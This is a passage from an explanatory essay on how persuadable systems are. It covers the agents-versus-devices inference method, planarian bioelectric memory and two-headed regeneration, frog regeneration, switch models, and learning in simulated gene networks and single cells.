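These replies show that the gain does not depend on one formula, but part of it comes from changing what is being predicted. Someone who knows which left-hand hollow the marble is in has only a one-in-seven chance of naming the next hollow, while someone who knows the side can predict the next side with certainty, which is an easier task. If both descriptions are used to predict the side, both do so perfectly. The simpler one still has an advantage, because its user needs only 1 bit of information about where the marble is, instead of 3. That saving is the part of persuadability that this approach can help to measure, namely how much detail an influencer can ignore for a given purpose.

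The score does not rank systems by persuadability. A clock whose hands step through 43,200 positions in twelve hours has about 15.4 bits of effective information, because each position leads to exactly one other. The heart network has less than a fifth of that. Causal emergence does not rank systems by persuadability either, because the tray of marbles shows it but cannot be trained.

Calculating effective information also requires a full table of how each state leads to the next. A pigeon's trainer doesn't need this kind of mechanistic knowledge. Even with the table, finding the best grouping of states is difficult, because there are 4,140 ways to group eight states and more than 10²⁶ ways to group 32. Hoel and Levin therefore used an algorithm that searches only some of them.

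### Agents and devices

An observer who has no such table can still watch what a system does. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. A *device*, in their terms, follows a rule that links what it has sensed and done to its next action. An *agent* chooses actions that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. If the observer starts out with equal confidence in the two kinds of explanation, Bayes' rule gives:

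P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over many possible agents or devices. This guards against explanations that are too flexible, because a collection of rules that could produce almost any behaviour gives a low probability to each particular behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their calculation, each agent aimed for one balloon, and each device reacted to its own last move and whatever was directly in front of it. A device could face 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there were 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible fixed rules. The table gives each explanation's score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the observed moves. Lower scores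 are better.

| Behaviour | Device cost | Agent cost | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon by a long route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changing balloons on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

A difference of d between two explanations' scores means odds of e^d to 1, so the straight route favours the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. The long route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but this balloon was hard to reach, and an imperfect attempt to reach it explained the route better than simple reactions did.

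The results depend on which explanations the observer considers. The agent that changed balloons scored 30.3 only because the observer allowed for agents that switch goals. When the observer considered only agents with a fixed goal, the score rose to 92.1 and the device explanation won. For the random moves, the method gave a 92% probability that the system was a device. But an observer who assumed that all four directions were equally likely at each of the 100 steps would have scored 138.6, which is lower, and so better, than the score of either explanation. A high probability therefore means only that one explanation did better than the other, and both may be poor.

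The method also depends on how the observer measures the length of an explanation. Orseau and colleagues note that a thermostat is about equally easy to describe as a device or as an agent. A neural network that plays the board game Go is more like Dennett's chess computer, since its goal is much easier to describe than its mechanism. If only length counted, though, a device description could include a program that works out the best action for any goal, so it would never need to be much longer than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider counting computing time too.

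This measure reflects one kind of mechanistic knowledge, since it tests whether an observer can predict a system from its goal without knowing how it reacts to each situation. It does not test whether the system can be influenced, so a guided missile would look very much like an agent even if nobody could redirect it after launch. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) separates approaches to agency that examine behaviour from those that examine internal architecture, and suggests that researchers taking the behavioural approach can interact with a system as well as watch it. An experimenter could do this with Orseau and colleagues' method by turning a dial or offering a reward, then checking whether the system's most probable goal has changed.

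### A fair comparison

An experimenter could also measure effort and knowledge more directly by giving several systems the same task. Suppose the target is to turn left at a blue light and right at a red light, with at least 90 out of 100 trials correct both on the day and a month later. A programmable toy car, a pigeon, a person and a robot with cultured neurons could all attempt this. The result would apply only to this task, so to support a broader claim, the experimenter would need to choose many tasks before seeing any results.

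The experimenter would then list the permitted interventions, such as altering parts or code, changing a stored target, giving rewards, and giving instructions. Teams would try each intervention on each system with the same budget. They would have to record failed attempts too, because a team that reported only its best method would hide how much effort it took to find it.

A full account of effort would include working hours, equipment, energy and the number of trials, and would count discovering a method separately from using it. The method that takes the least effort can depend on how many systems someone wants to change. Suppose reprogramming takes 1,000 hours to develop and one hour per system, while training takes ten hours to develop and five hours per system. Training then takes less total time for up to 247 systems, and reprogramming takes less for 248 or more. All of this is the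 influencer's effort, whereas search efficiency concerns the effort that a system saves in its own search.

The experimenter also needs a consistent rule for counting earlier work, such as the years a person spent learning a language and the manufacturer's work on making the toy car programmable. The experimenter can reasonably leave out both if the question is how easily someone can influence these systems today, but leaving out only one would bias the comparison.

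The experimenter could measure mechanistic knowledge by varying what the teams know. One team might receive only the equipment for sending signals and observing responses, while another also received a wiring diagram. The diagram's value would be how much it reduced the effort needed to succeed. If a map of the pigeon's brain saved the trainers no time, that would be good evidence that training does not depend on knowing the bird's anatomy. Reprogramming the toy car would depend on what its manual contains if the programmers could do nothing with the car until they had it.

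The experiment would measure the time, knowledge and money each system requires, and these measures might rank the systems differently. A person might need only one sentence of instruction but charge for every hour of work, while the toy car might take a day to program and then cost almost nothing to run. If one system requires no more than another on every measure, and less on at least one, it is more persuadable for that task. If one requires less time and the other less knowledge, someone has to decide how much time and knowledge matter before ranking the systems.

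## Can tissues be steered by changing a stored goal?

Biologists who want a body to grow differently usually look for a gene or molecule to alter, much as a repairer alters the parts of a clock. Levin argues that the tissue that builds a body belongs further along the axis of persuadability, with the thermostat. *Morphogenesis*, the process by which cells build and repair the shape of a body, would then have a setpoint that someone could change, leaving the cells to do the building. Levin (2024) explains in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* that this requires knowing where a system stores its setpoint and how the system interprets it. He hopes that people will be able to draw an organ on a screen and receive a list of stimuli that get cells to build it.

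Tissue belongs in the same class as a thermostat only if someone can change its target without rewiring it and it then corrects its own deviations from the new target.

### How cells sustain a voltage pattern

Every living cell keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Pumps move ions (charged atoms such as potassium and sodium) across the membrane, and *ion channels*, which are protein pores, let particular ions flow back. If only potassium can cross, the voltage at room temperature is:

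voltage = 58 millivolts × log₁₀(potassium outside ÷ potassium inside)

If a membrane let only potassium through, the inside of the cell would be at −58 millivolts with ten times as much potassium inside as outside, and at zero with equal amounts. Real membranes let several kinds of ion through, so the voltage also depends on which channels are open. A cell is *depolarised* when its inside is less negative than usual and *hyperpolarised* when it is more negative.

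*Gap junctions* are channels that join the insides of neighbouring cells and bring their voltages closer together. Suppose two cells would have voltages of −60 and −20 millivolts if separate, and that current flows between them as easily as through each cell's membrane when they are joined. Joining them reduces the difference from 40 millivolts to about 13, and a drug that closes the junctions reverses this. Tissue whose cells are joined this way can therefore have broad regions of similar voltage, which break up into smaller ones when the junctions close.

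Levin notes that many ion channels and gap junctions are sensitive to voltage. A voltage pattern can therefore maintain itself, because a cell's voltage can hold open the channels that produce it. Outside the brain and muscles, these voltages mostly change slowly, without the millisecond spikes of neurons. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, a review of research on planarian flatworms, lists cell division, specialisation, movement and death among the processes these voltages affect.

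### One head or two

If someone cuts the head and tail off the planarian *Dugesia japonica*, the middle piece normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. In 2010 Oviedo and colleagues reported that brief exposure to octanol, an alcohol that blocks gap junctions, could make pieces grow a head at each end. Silencing the genes for three gap-junction proteins had the same effect, so the second head probably did not come from an unrelated action of the drug.

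Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, looked more closely at the worms that seemed unaffected by the treatment. Within half an hour of cutting, they put middle pieces of worms into an octanol solution, about a fifth of a drop in half a litre of water, and renewed it daily for three days. The pieces then regrew in spring water until day 21. Of 593 pieces, 25% grew two heads, 72% looked normal, and the other 3% or so had irregular shapes and no eyes.

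When the team removed both heads from 100 of the two-headed worms, all 100 middle pieces grew two heads again in plain water. Repeated cuts over several months gave the same result. Octanol leaves the worms' tissues within about a day, so the drug could not have been maintaining the second head.

The treatment seemed to have failed in the worms that looked normal. But when Durant and colleagues cut these worms again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the first cut, 23% grew two heads. Untreated worms cut in this way grow only one. The team called the normal-looking worms *cryptic* because the change was not visible in their anatomy.

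| Worms that were cut | Treatment after the cut | Result | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Octanol | 25% two-headed | 593 |
| Cryptic | Water | 23% two-headed | 155 |
| Cryptic | Octanol again | 24.5% two-headed | 439 |
| Cryptic | Hyperpolarising drug | 1% two-headed | 100 |
| Two-headed | Water | 100% two-headed | 100 |
| Two-headed | Hyperpolarising drug | 34% one-headed | 102 |

If a cryptic worm has a one-in-four chance of growing a second head at each cut, about 42% of such worms would still have one head after three more cuts (0.75³). Neighbouring pieces of the same worm can grow different numbers of heads, so the result is not fixed in advance for each animal.

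A genetic explanation is unlikely because the worms were clones, octanol does not cause mutations, and a second drug could reverse the change. Planarian anatomy also withstands many genetic changes. Levin points out that some species reproduce by splitting and regrowing, so they accumulate mutations and their cells can differ in chromosome number, yet they regrow the correct body almost every time.

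### Reading future anatomy from voltage

Durant and colleagues found that the cryptic worms resembled untreated ones in markers of mature head tissue, the activity of a gene that turns on early in head formation, the activity of a gene typical of tails, and the distribution of dividing stem cells. A dye that glows more brightly in depolarised cells did reveal a difference. The head end of a normal worm is more depolarised than the tail. The cryptic worms that later grew two heads had a second depolarised region at the tail, so the voltage there was like that of a head although the anatomy was that of a tail.

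This mismatch is the main reason for describing the voltage pattern as a stored target. A thermostat set to 22 °C in a room at 17 °C stores a temperature that the room has not yet reached. Similarly, the cryptic worm's voltage pattern corresponded to a body that it did not have but might build after an injury.

The team then tested whether changing the voltage would change the anatomy. They cut two-headed worms and treated them with SCH-28080, a drug that hyperpolarises planarian tissue by blocking an ion pump. About a third regrew as one-headed worms and stayed that way through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 worms given only the solvent remained two-headed. The researchers had predicted the direction of the change from the voltage pattern, so the result is stronger evidence than the dye images alone.

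The dye images show only the outermost 50 micrometres or so of the worm. The published comparison covers the cryptic worms that went on to grow two heads, so it does not establish whether the ones that grew a single head again lacked the second depolarised region. Since neighbouring pieces can differ, the pattern probably sets the odds of a second head rather than determining whether one grows. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, the drug can leave normal pieces with no head at all, so it may have worked partly by suppressing head growth in general. But that would not explain why the worms kept growing one head and one tail after the drug was gone.

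Even if the voltage pattern is a memory, a cryptic worm may have faulty control over regrowth rather than a new stored target. In Durant and colleagues' own model, a signal passing from front to back keeps regrowth on course in a normal worm. Octanol interrupts this signal while the worm regrows, and the depolarised tail then prevents it from restarting, so heads and tails compete at random at later wounds. The two-headed worm is a better example of a rewritten target, because it rebuilds the same unusual body every time.

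*The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals in the Regeneration of Planarian Anterior/Posterior Polarity* (Durant, Bischof and colleagues, 2019) investigated how early voltage matters. The researchers depolarised worm pieces for only the first three hours after cutting and confirmed that the chemicals had washed out. Gene activity had changed by six hours, and the pieces grew two heads. The earliest difference in gene activity then known between front and back wounds, in a gene called *notum*, also appears at six hours. Voltage can therefore influence the choice between head and tail before this difference appears.

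It can also influence the choice later. In the 2017 experiments, some pieces spent two days in water, long enough for a tail gene to become active at the back wound, and then three days in octanol. By day five, the gene's activity had disappeared in three of ten worms and weakened in three others.

### Genes and nerves

Gene activity, as well as voltage, can change the number of heads. Blocking the gene *β-catenin-1* makes heads grow in place of tails, and *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians* notes that it also makes heads appear around the edges of uninjured worms. *Planarian microtubules form a network within muscle and regulate injury-induced genes* describes part of the normal sequence in a related species. Any wound activates a gene called *wnt1* in muscle, which promotes tails through *β-catenin-1*. Forward-facing wounds also activate *notum*, which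 inhibits this pathway and so allows a head to form. Researchers have not yet settled what fundamentally determines whether a wound grows a head or a tail.

Durant and colleagues reply that voltage acts earlier than these genes, and that the genetic models do not explain why the two-headed form persists after so many cuts. But voltage could act earlier without storing information, just as the first domino in a row falls before the others but holds no record of the pattern they will make.

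The record could instead lie in the nerves. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), in *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, built a computer model in which nerve fibres carry head-promoting molecules in one direction and tail-promoting molecules in the other. They tested it with small rectangles cut from the edge of the worm, where most nerves run at right angles to the head-to-tail axis. In all 94 of these pieces, the new axis formed at right angles to the old one. Another 103 pieces of the same size and shape, which included part of a main nerve cord running along the body, all kept the original axis.

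Nerves could also explain why two-headed worms regrow two heads after being cut. In *Nervous System and Tissue Polarity Dynamically Adapt to New Morphologies in Planaria*, Bischof, Day and colleagues (2019) found that the nervous system changes direction to suit the new body. Signals from the brain also reorient the cilia, the tiny beating hairs on the worm's surface. A middle piece of a two-headed worm would then contain nerves running towards both ends, which might be enough to produce two heads again.

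A lasting change to the body's direction can arise without a drug. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* describes a microscopic flatworm that sometimes grows an extra head spontaneously. The experimenters cut five such worms and kept the middle pieces, each with a backward-facing head. Three pieces kept this head, and when they later reproduced by dividing, the new heads faced the same way. The other two began to reabsorb theirs.

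Cryptic worms are harder to explain by nerves, because the nerve-tissue marker showed a brain at only one end. But the marker does not show which way individual fibres carry molecules, so a cryptic worm's nerves could still differ from a normal worm's.

### Eyes, legs and faces in frogs

In frog embryos, voltage affects where eyes form. Pai, Vandenberg and colleagues (2012) found in *Neurally Derived Tissues in Xenopus laevis Embryos Exhibit a Consistent Bioelectrical Left-Right Asymmetry* that hyperpolarised cells mark the places where eyes will develop, usually on the right side first. Adding a depolarising ion channel to both sides of the embryo mainly disrupted the right eye. In a companion experiment, Pai, Levin and others injected RNA for ion channels into cells that would not normally make eyes. Some embryos grew well-formed eyes far outside the head, including in the gut and on the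 tail.

The experimenters only had to change a voltage for the embryo's cells to produce the lens and retina, but this does not show that the voltage was a stored goal. In fruit flies, activating a single gene can make eyes grow on legs and wings, and few people would call that gene a goal. Both experiments may just start a programme that the cells already have.

Murugan and colleagues' experiment on adult frogs' legs, which Levin and Resnik cite, raises a similar problem. *Limb-localized induction of regeneration reshapes brain and amputation-site transcriptional states* describes 18 female frogs from this experiment, each of which had lost its right hind leg at mid-thigh. An hour later, nine received a silk-gel cap containing five drugs, which stayed on the stump for 24 hours, and the other nine received no device. Another group in the original experiment wore the cap without the drugs,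 so the team could separate the drugs' effects from those of covering the wound. Over about 18 months, the treated frogs regrew much of the leg, including toe-like projections, although these had no bone.

The five drugs were growth hormone, a protein that supports nerve growth, retinoic acid (a form of vitamin A that helps pattern embryos), a compound that limits scarring and another that limits inflammation. The experiment is good evidence that a short treatment can start a long period of growth. But none of the drugs was chosen to set a voltage, so the experiment doesn't test whether a voltage pattern stores the shape of the leg.

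Experiments on tadpoles come closer to such a test. Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* describes tadpoles that regrew amputated legs after a change in voltage. The new legs had toes and toenails, although the voltage change specified neither. If a stored target guided this growth, it was already in the tissue, and the experimenters triggered the growth without changing the target.

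The best evidence that tissue can correct errors comes from tadpoles with misplaced facial organs. In 2012 Vandenberg, Adams and Levin deformed the faces of frog embryos and followed the animals for several months. Jaws and gill arches moved towards their normal shapes and positions, and displaced organs took different routes from those in normal development. Suppose an organ normally moves two millimetres forwards but starts one millimetre too far back. If its movements were fixed, it would finish one millimetre short. It has to travel three millimetres to reach the right place, so something must adjust the movement to the error.

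This ability depends on how the face became deformed. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, exposed embryos to one of two drugs and then moved them to clean water. They measured the faces around the time the tadpoles began to feed and again when their hind-leg buds had appeared. After thioridazine, the shape of the eyes and the angle of the mouth returned to normal, and two cartilages of the lower jaw improved but still differed from those of untreated tadpoles. After ivermectin, the defects persisted or worsened, and one of the jaw cartilages became more abnormal in every animal. The shape of the eyes was normal at the first measurement but abnormal at the second.

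The researchers counted a feature as corrected when it no longer differed significantly from the untreated group. This standard is fairly generous because it can miss small differences, but the contrast between the drugs is still clear. Ivermectin may have damaged the mechanism that corrects deformities, and Jones and colleagues did find unusual nerve patterns in these tadpoles. Ivermectin also opens chloride channels, so it might have changed a voltage-based target, in which case the tissue was accurately building the wrong face. Or there may be no general target, and only some deformities trigger repair.

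### A switch between stable states

A network can change permanently after a brief stimulus without representing any goal. Let x be the state of such a network, where −1 leads to one head and 1 leads to two. A simple equation for it is:

dx/dt = x − x³ + u

Here u is the push that an experimenter applies. Without a push, x stays at −1 or 1 and returns there after a small disturbance. A push of 1 moves x from −1 past the midpoint in about 1.4 units of time, and x then continues to 1 even if the push stops. A push below the threshold of about 0.38, such as 0.3, never flips the switch, however long it lasts.

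This equation reproduces the permanent effect of a brief treatment and its reversal by an opposite push. Such a switch has no more of a goal than a ball in a bowl with two hollows. Durant and colleagues themselves call the voltage pattern a switch with several stable states. Their cryptic worms would need a separate state, because they keep the same one-in-four odds from one cut to the next.

However, a mechanism can work by switching and still store a goal. A digital thermostat keeps its setpoint in electronic switches, each with two stable states. The setpoint is a target because the rest of the device compares the room's temperature with it. The rival readings of the flatworm experiments therefore differ mainly on whether growing tissue uses the voltage pattern as a target in the same way.

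Planarians regrow from pieces of very different sizes, as small as 1/250 of a worm, and stop when the body is complete. This is one argument that tissue compares its current shape with a stored goal. Pietak and colleagues' model shows that such regrowth can happen without an explicit comparison. Its equations describe how molecules form, break down and travel along nerves, and they produce the right gradients in both large and small pieces. The tadpole faces are harder to explain this way because the organs changed their routes, though a sufficiently detailed model of forces between neighbouring tissues might explain them.

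The variety of possible outcomes also matters, since a two-way switch can store only one bit. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), octanol caused a different planarian species to grow heads shaped like those of three other species. Together with its normal head, that makes four shapes, which could still be a short list of stable states. Levin's example of deer antlers suggests a richer memory. A wound to a growing antler can lead to an extra branch at the same place in later years, even though the wounded antler has fallen off. The animal must therefore store a record of the wound's position somewhere other than in that antler.

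### Experiments that could separate the readings

The simplest test would be to image every cryptic worm before cutting it, then compare those that grow one head with those that grow two. If the voltage pattern guides regrowth, worms with more strongly depolarised tails should be more likely to grow a second head. If the two groups look alike, the pattern may only be a sign that the normal signal has failed.

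A better test would use a feature that can vary continuously, such as head size, which voltage also affects. Researchers could set the voltage at ten evenly spaced levels and measure the heads that grow. Head size should change gradually across the levels if voltage acts like a dial, but jump at some level if it acts like a switch. They could also try to write a pattern that no planarian normally has, such as a head on the left side. If the worm built that body and rebuilt it after further cuts in plain water, the result would be hard to explain as a choice among existing states.

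An experimenter could test whether a tissue compares its state with a stored goal and corrects the difference by disturbing the tissue as it grows. For example, she could move part of a regrowing organ to several different starting positions. If it reached the same final position from all of them by different routes, the tissue would be correcting errors. She could do the same in tadpoles treated with ivermectin. Parts that consistently moved towards the same abnormal positions would suggest a changed target, while parts that stayed where she put them would suggest that the correcting machinery had failed.

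Researchers could separate the effects of voltage from those of nerves by cutting pieces from the edges of cryptic worms. In these pieces, the nerves should turn the new axis sideways, as in Pietak and colleagues' experiment. If second heads still appeared in about a quarter of the pieces, the cryptic change would not depend on the main nerve cords. Precise experiments of this kind have been difficult because, as of 2017, nobody could add new ion channels to planarians genetically, and drugs applied to the whole animal cannot produce a detailed voltage pattern.

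The answer would matter even to someone who, like Levin and Resnik, judges a goal by whether the tools of control theory work. If tissue acts as a switch, an experimenter can only choose among bodies that are already stable states of the tissue. A programmable setpoint would let her specify new ones, as Levin's drawing system would require.

### The cost of finding and using each treatment

Making a two-headed flatworm takes little effort once someone knows the method. At a success rate of 25%, it takes four middle pieces on average to obtain one. In Oviedo and colleagues' experiment, all the pieces cut from just in front of the tail grew two heads. Making a worm two-headed and then reversing the change succeeds in about 8.5% of cases (0.25 × 0.34), so it takes around twelve middle pieces and six weeks. The octanol step requires no map of the worm's voltages, but the researchers chose the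 reversal drug for its known effect on voltage.

Finding all this out took much more work. The results in the table alone come from almost 1,500 pieces, each of which took about three weeks to regrow, and they built on the 2010 experiments. If the findings are later used 100 times, that is about 15 regrown pieces per use.

The frogs needed care for as long as their legs were growing. *A Tunable Silk Hydrogel Device for Studying Limb Regeneration* (Golding, Guay and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier problem with the silk device, whose gel contracted and exerted force on the animal. Giving the five drugs together doesn't show which of them the frogs need. Testing all 32 possible combinations, including no drugs, on nine frogs each would take 288 frogs. Growing eyes outside the head required injecting suitable ion-channel RNA into chosen cells of early embryos. The tadpoles' faces needed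 no corrective treatment, so they are not an example of anyone steering tissue.

Octanol is most fairly compared with other treatments that produce two-headed worms. Pietak and colleagues injected worms for three days to silence *β-catenin*, and every piece from the head end then grew two heads, with lower rates towards the tail. Bromocriptine, a drug that acts on receptors for the chemical messengers serotonin and dopamine, produced two heads in 90% of 81 pieces from just in front of the tail. Octanol therefore has no clear advantage for producing a two-headed worm once. Its known advantage is that the worm grows two heads again after later cuts without further treatment.

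## Can cells and molecular networks be trained?

Training is the next tool after changing a setpoint on the axis of persuadability. Dogs and pigeons clearly respond to it, and Levin suspects that single cells do too, and perhaps even the gene regulatory networks inside them. If he is right, doctors might one day keep a patient's cells from becoming resistant to a drug by changing what else they give and when, without editing any genes.

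To show that a cell has learned, an experimenter has to show that its behaviour depends on the particular pattern of its earlier experience, and rule out simpler causes such as fatigue. A lasting change is not enough, because lasting changes can happen without learning. A bent spoon stays bent, and octanol can permanently change how a flatworm regrows.

### Kinds of learning and their controls

In *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, Abramson and Levin (2021) recommend testing unfamiliar organisms with the methods of behaviourism, a tradition in psychology that studies what a subject does without assuming anything about what happens inside it. The simplest kinds of learning involve one repeated stimulus. In *habituation* the response gets weaker, as when someone stops noticing a ticking clock. In *sensitisation* it gets stronger, as when a dripping tap becomes harder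 to bear.

*Associative conditioning* links two events. In Ivan Pavlov's experiments, food made a dog salivate, but a neutral stimulus, such as a sound, at first did not. After the sound had repeatedly come just before the food, the sound alone made the dog salivate. The pigeons that pecked at dance videos for grain showed another kind of associative conditioning, in which the consequences of an action change how often the animal does it.

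Other processes can look like learning. A response may weaken because the animal is tired, so experimenters check whether it still responds normally to a different stimulus. An animal that has just been fed may be so aroused that it reacts to any sound, even one that never came with food. Abramson and Levin therefore recommend running several control groups alongside the animals that receive the sound and food together.

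| Control group | What it receives | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral stimulus only | Sound | Whether repetition alone makes the sound effective |
| Strong stimulus only | Food | Whether the response to food stays steady |
| Blank | Neither | How behaviour changes over time anyway |
| Unpaired | Sound and food at separate times | Whether exposure to both is enough without pairing |
| Discrimination | One sound with food, another without | Whether the response is specific to the paired sound |

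The unpaired group is especially useful because its animals get the same sounds and food as the trained ones, and only the timing differs. If trained animals hear the sound every ten minutes, the unpaired animals should get either a sound or some food every five minutes, so that both groups hear the sound about equally often.

A system can also fail to learn because of how it is tested. Abramson and Levin describe crabs that did badly at pressing a lever while clamped in place but learned to do it in a small box.

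### How to condition a simulated gene network

Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, looked for these kinds of learning in 35 published models of the networks inside cells. Each model is a set of equations for how quickly the amounts of molecules such as gene products and proteins change. In 2021 Biswas and others had reported several kinds of memory in simpler models, in which each gene was either on or off. The models in the 2022 paper let the amounts vary continuously, which made it possible to look for gradual changes such as habituation.

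To condition a network, the researchers gave three of its molecules the roles of the sound, the food and the saliva. They first let the network run undisturbed and recorded each molecule's highest and lowest levels. To stimulate a molecule, they held it at 100 times its highest level or at a hundredth of its lowest. They counted the molecule in the saliva role as responding if its average level at least doubled or halved.

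Before training, the researchers checked that the strong stimulus changed the response molecule and that the neutral one did not. They then applied both stimuli together. If the neutral stimulus could afterward change the response molecule by itself, the network had what they call associative memory. The equations stayed the same, so training altered only the amounts of the molecules.

A toy network shows how this can happen. It has a strong stimulus S, a neutral stimulus N, a response, and a switch M that stays on once turned on. The response occurs when S is on, or when N and M are both on. In version A, M turns on only if S and N are on together, while in version B, S is enough to turn it on. The table shows whether N alone produces the response after each history of stimulation.

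| Earlier experience | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| N only | No | No |
| S only | No | Yes |
| S and N at separate times | No | Yes |
| S and N together | Yes | Yes |

If we test the two versions by pairing the stimuli and then trying N, both pass. But only version A has learned an association, because the pairing made no difference in version B. Biswas and colleagues distinguish associative memory from *transfer memory*, in which the strong stimulus alone makes the neutral one effective. However, their test for associative memory doesn't exclude networks that also show transfer memory, and it has no unpaired condition, so some of their associative cases may resemble version B. They could check this easily, because a simulation can be restarted from exactly the same state and given a different sequence of stimuli.

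### What the simulated networks remembered

Biswas and colleagues tested for three other kinds of memory. In the simplest, the response stays changed after the strong stimulus ends. In another, it stays changed only if both stimuli were applied together. In the last, the neutral stimulus has no effect right after pairing but has one after a rest. Of the 35 networks, 31 showed at least one of the five kinds, and three of the other four had fewer than four molecules.

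These memories were often durable but not very flexible. Among 30 networks whose response stayed changed after the strong stimulus, 12 lost more than half of these memories over much longer delays. Adding random noise preserved the memories in most networks and created some new ones. But when the researchers trained a second association after the first, every network lost both.

The team compared the biological networks with 500 random ones, each with ten components and similar patterns of connection. Four of the five kinds of memory were more common in the biological networks. The exception was associative memory, the kind that most resembles Pavlov's experiments. The claim in the paper's abstract that random networks do not show similar memory behaviour is too broad. The networks also differed in more than their wiring. The biological models used equations for chemical reactions, while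 the random ones used a generic equation for genes that regulate one another, so some of the differences in memory could come from the choice of equation.

To test for habituation, the researchers stimulated a molecule six times. The response had to fall by at least a third each time, so the sixth was at most 13% of the first. All 27 of the biological models they could test had at least one pair of molecules that met this standard. The biological and random networks did not differ significantly (p = 0.15). Sensitisation was much more common in the biological networks, so evolution may have favoured it, though the same doubt about the equations applies.

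In the habituation example that Biswas and colleagues explain in detail, the stimulated molecule never returned to its starting level between rounds, so later rounds could not change it as much and the response shrank. This is closer to fatigue than to a person getting used to a clock, because the stimulus had become weaker. Such habituation could still matter in medicine, since a drug that loses its effect is a problem whatever the mechanism. In 17 of the 27 networks, stimulating a different molecule restored at least some of the lost responses.

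*AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a 2025 preprint, describes a way to find stimuli that erase a chosen memory without changing the network's connections. Networks with more causal emergence tended to learn better. Training had raised the networks' causal emergence, and it stayed higher after the stimuli erased the memories, so a network with high causal emergence may no longer remember its training.

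### Have experiments in living cells confirmed the simulations?

Biswas and colleagues simulated each network in isolation, although a living cell has many networks that affect one another. The team left laboratory tests for later work. In a planned project described by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Levin's group would run such tests and build equipment for finding training methods. More recent work on the subject is still largely theoretical. *Trainable computation in many-to-many molecular networks*, presented at a physics meeting in 2026, proposes that certain molecules in a cell could adjust their own levels after each stimulus, much as the connections in an artificial neural network change during training. In theory, this would allow Pavlovian conditioning.

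Experiments have found some features of learning in living cells. Lissek (2025) lists habituation in PC12 cells, which come from a rat tumour, and short- and long-term memory in single mammalian cells. Non-neural cells also show the advantage of spaced training, which The Scientist's *Non-neuronal cells can remember certain stimuli* explains with earlier work on sea slugs. In that work, a single stimulus produced a memory that lasted minutes, while repeated, spaced stimuli produced one that lasted days or weeks. The cell experiments show that a cell's response can depend on the timing of earlier stimuli. They do not test the more specific prediction from the simulations, that pairing two chosen molecules will give one of them control over a third.

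Two studies of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* also leave open whether an individual cell can be trained. *Irreversibility in Bacterial Regulatory Networks* (2024) uses a reconstruction of the bacterium's gene network to predict that briefly disturbing a gene can cause lasting changes in gene activity that daughter cells inherit. This would be a memory of one event, not an association between two. *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks* (2025) describes *E. coli* as capable of associative learning because it relates stimuli that tend to occur in a set order, one of which is a rise in temperature. But natural selection can produce such a link over many generations, whereas a trained cell would have to form a new one during its lifetime.

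### Habituation in slime moulds and *Stentor*

The best evidence for learning in single cells concerns habituation. In the slime mould experiments that Levin cites, *Physarum* had to cross a bridge of jelly containing quinine, a bitter repellent, to reach its food. It showed a clear aversion to the bridge at first, but the aversion faded over five days of repeated exposure. *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that slime moulds habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. A slime mould that was simply tired, or had lost its sensitivity to chemicals in general, would have treated both the same way. The habituated response also persisted when a slime mould fused with a genetically identical one.

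Researchers have begun to study how *Physarum* habituates. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* (Yoneoka and Takamatsu, 2023) cites evidence that habituation involves chemicals stored inside the cell, and investigates whether the network of tubes that carries the cell's contents plays a part. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026) later modelled the process. If stored quinine weakens the aversion, some people may prefer to call this tolerance, but the change would still meet the behavioural definition of habituation, which doesn't specify a mechanism.

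*Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped single cell, curls into a ball when something disturbs it. The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* describes a 2023 experiment in which a device repeatedly jolted dishes of these cells. At first they curled up after every jolt, but more and more of them stayed open as the jolts continued.

Work on a related species, *Stentor roeseli*, shows how a failed replication can mislead. In the early twentieth century the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings irritated *S. roeseli* repeatedly and saw it try one defence after another, including bending away, contracting and finally letting go of its perch. Later researchers could not reproduce this, and many experts dismissed his work. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) write in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* that the later researchers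 had used the wrong species, and that recent work with the right one has supported Jennings.

### The dispute over association in single cells

Evidence that single cells can associate two events is much weaker. *Where Association Ends* (Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues, 2021) reviews associative learning in invertebrates, plants and protists (the group that includes *Stentor* and *Paramecium*) to see how far it extends. It describes research on minimal cognition as assuming that even bacteria are sentient. Experimenters can test for conditioning without that assumption, but they need good controls and repeatable results, and much of the work on protists has lacked one or the other.

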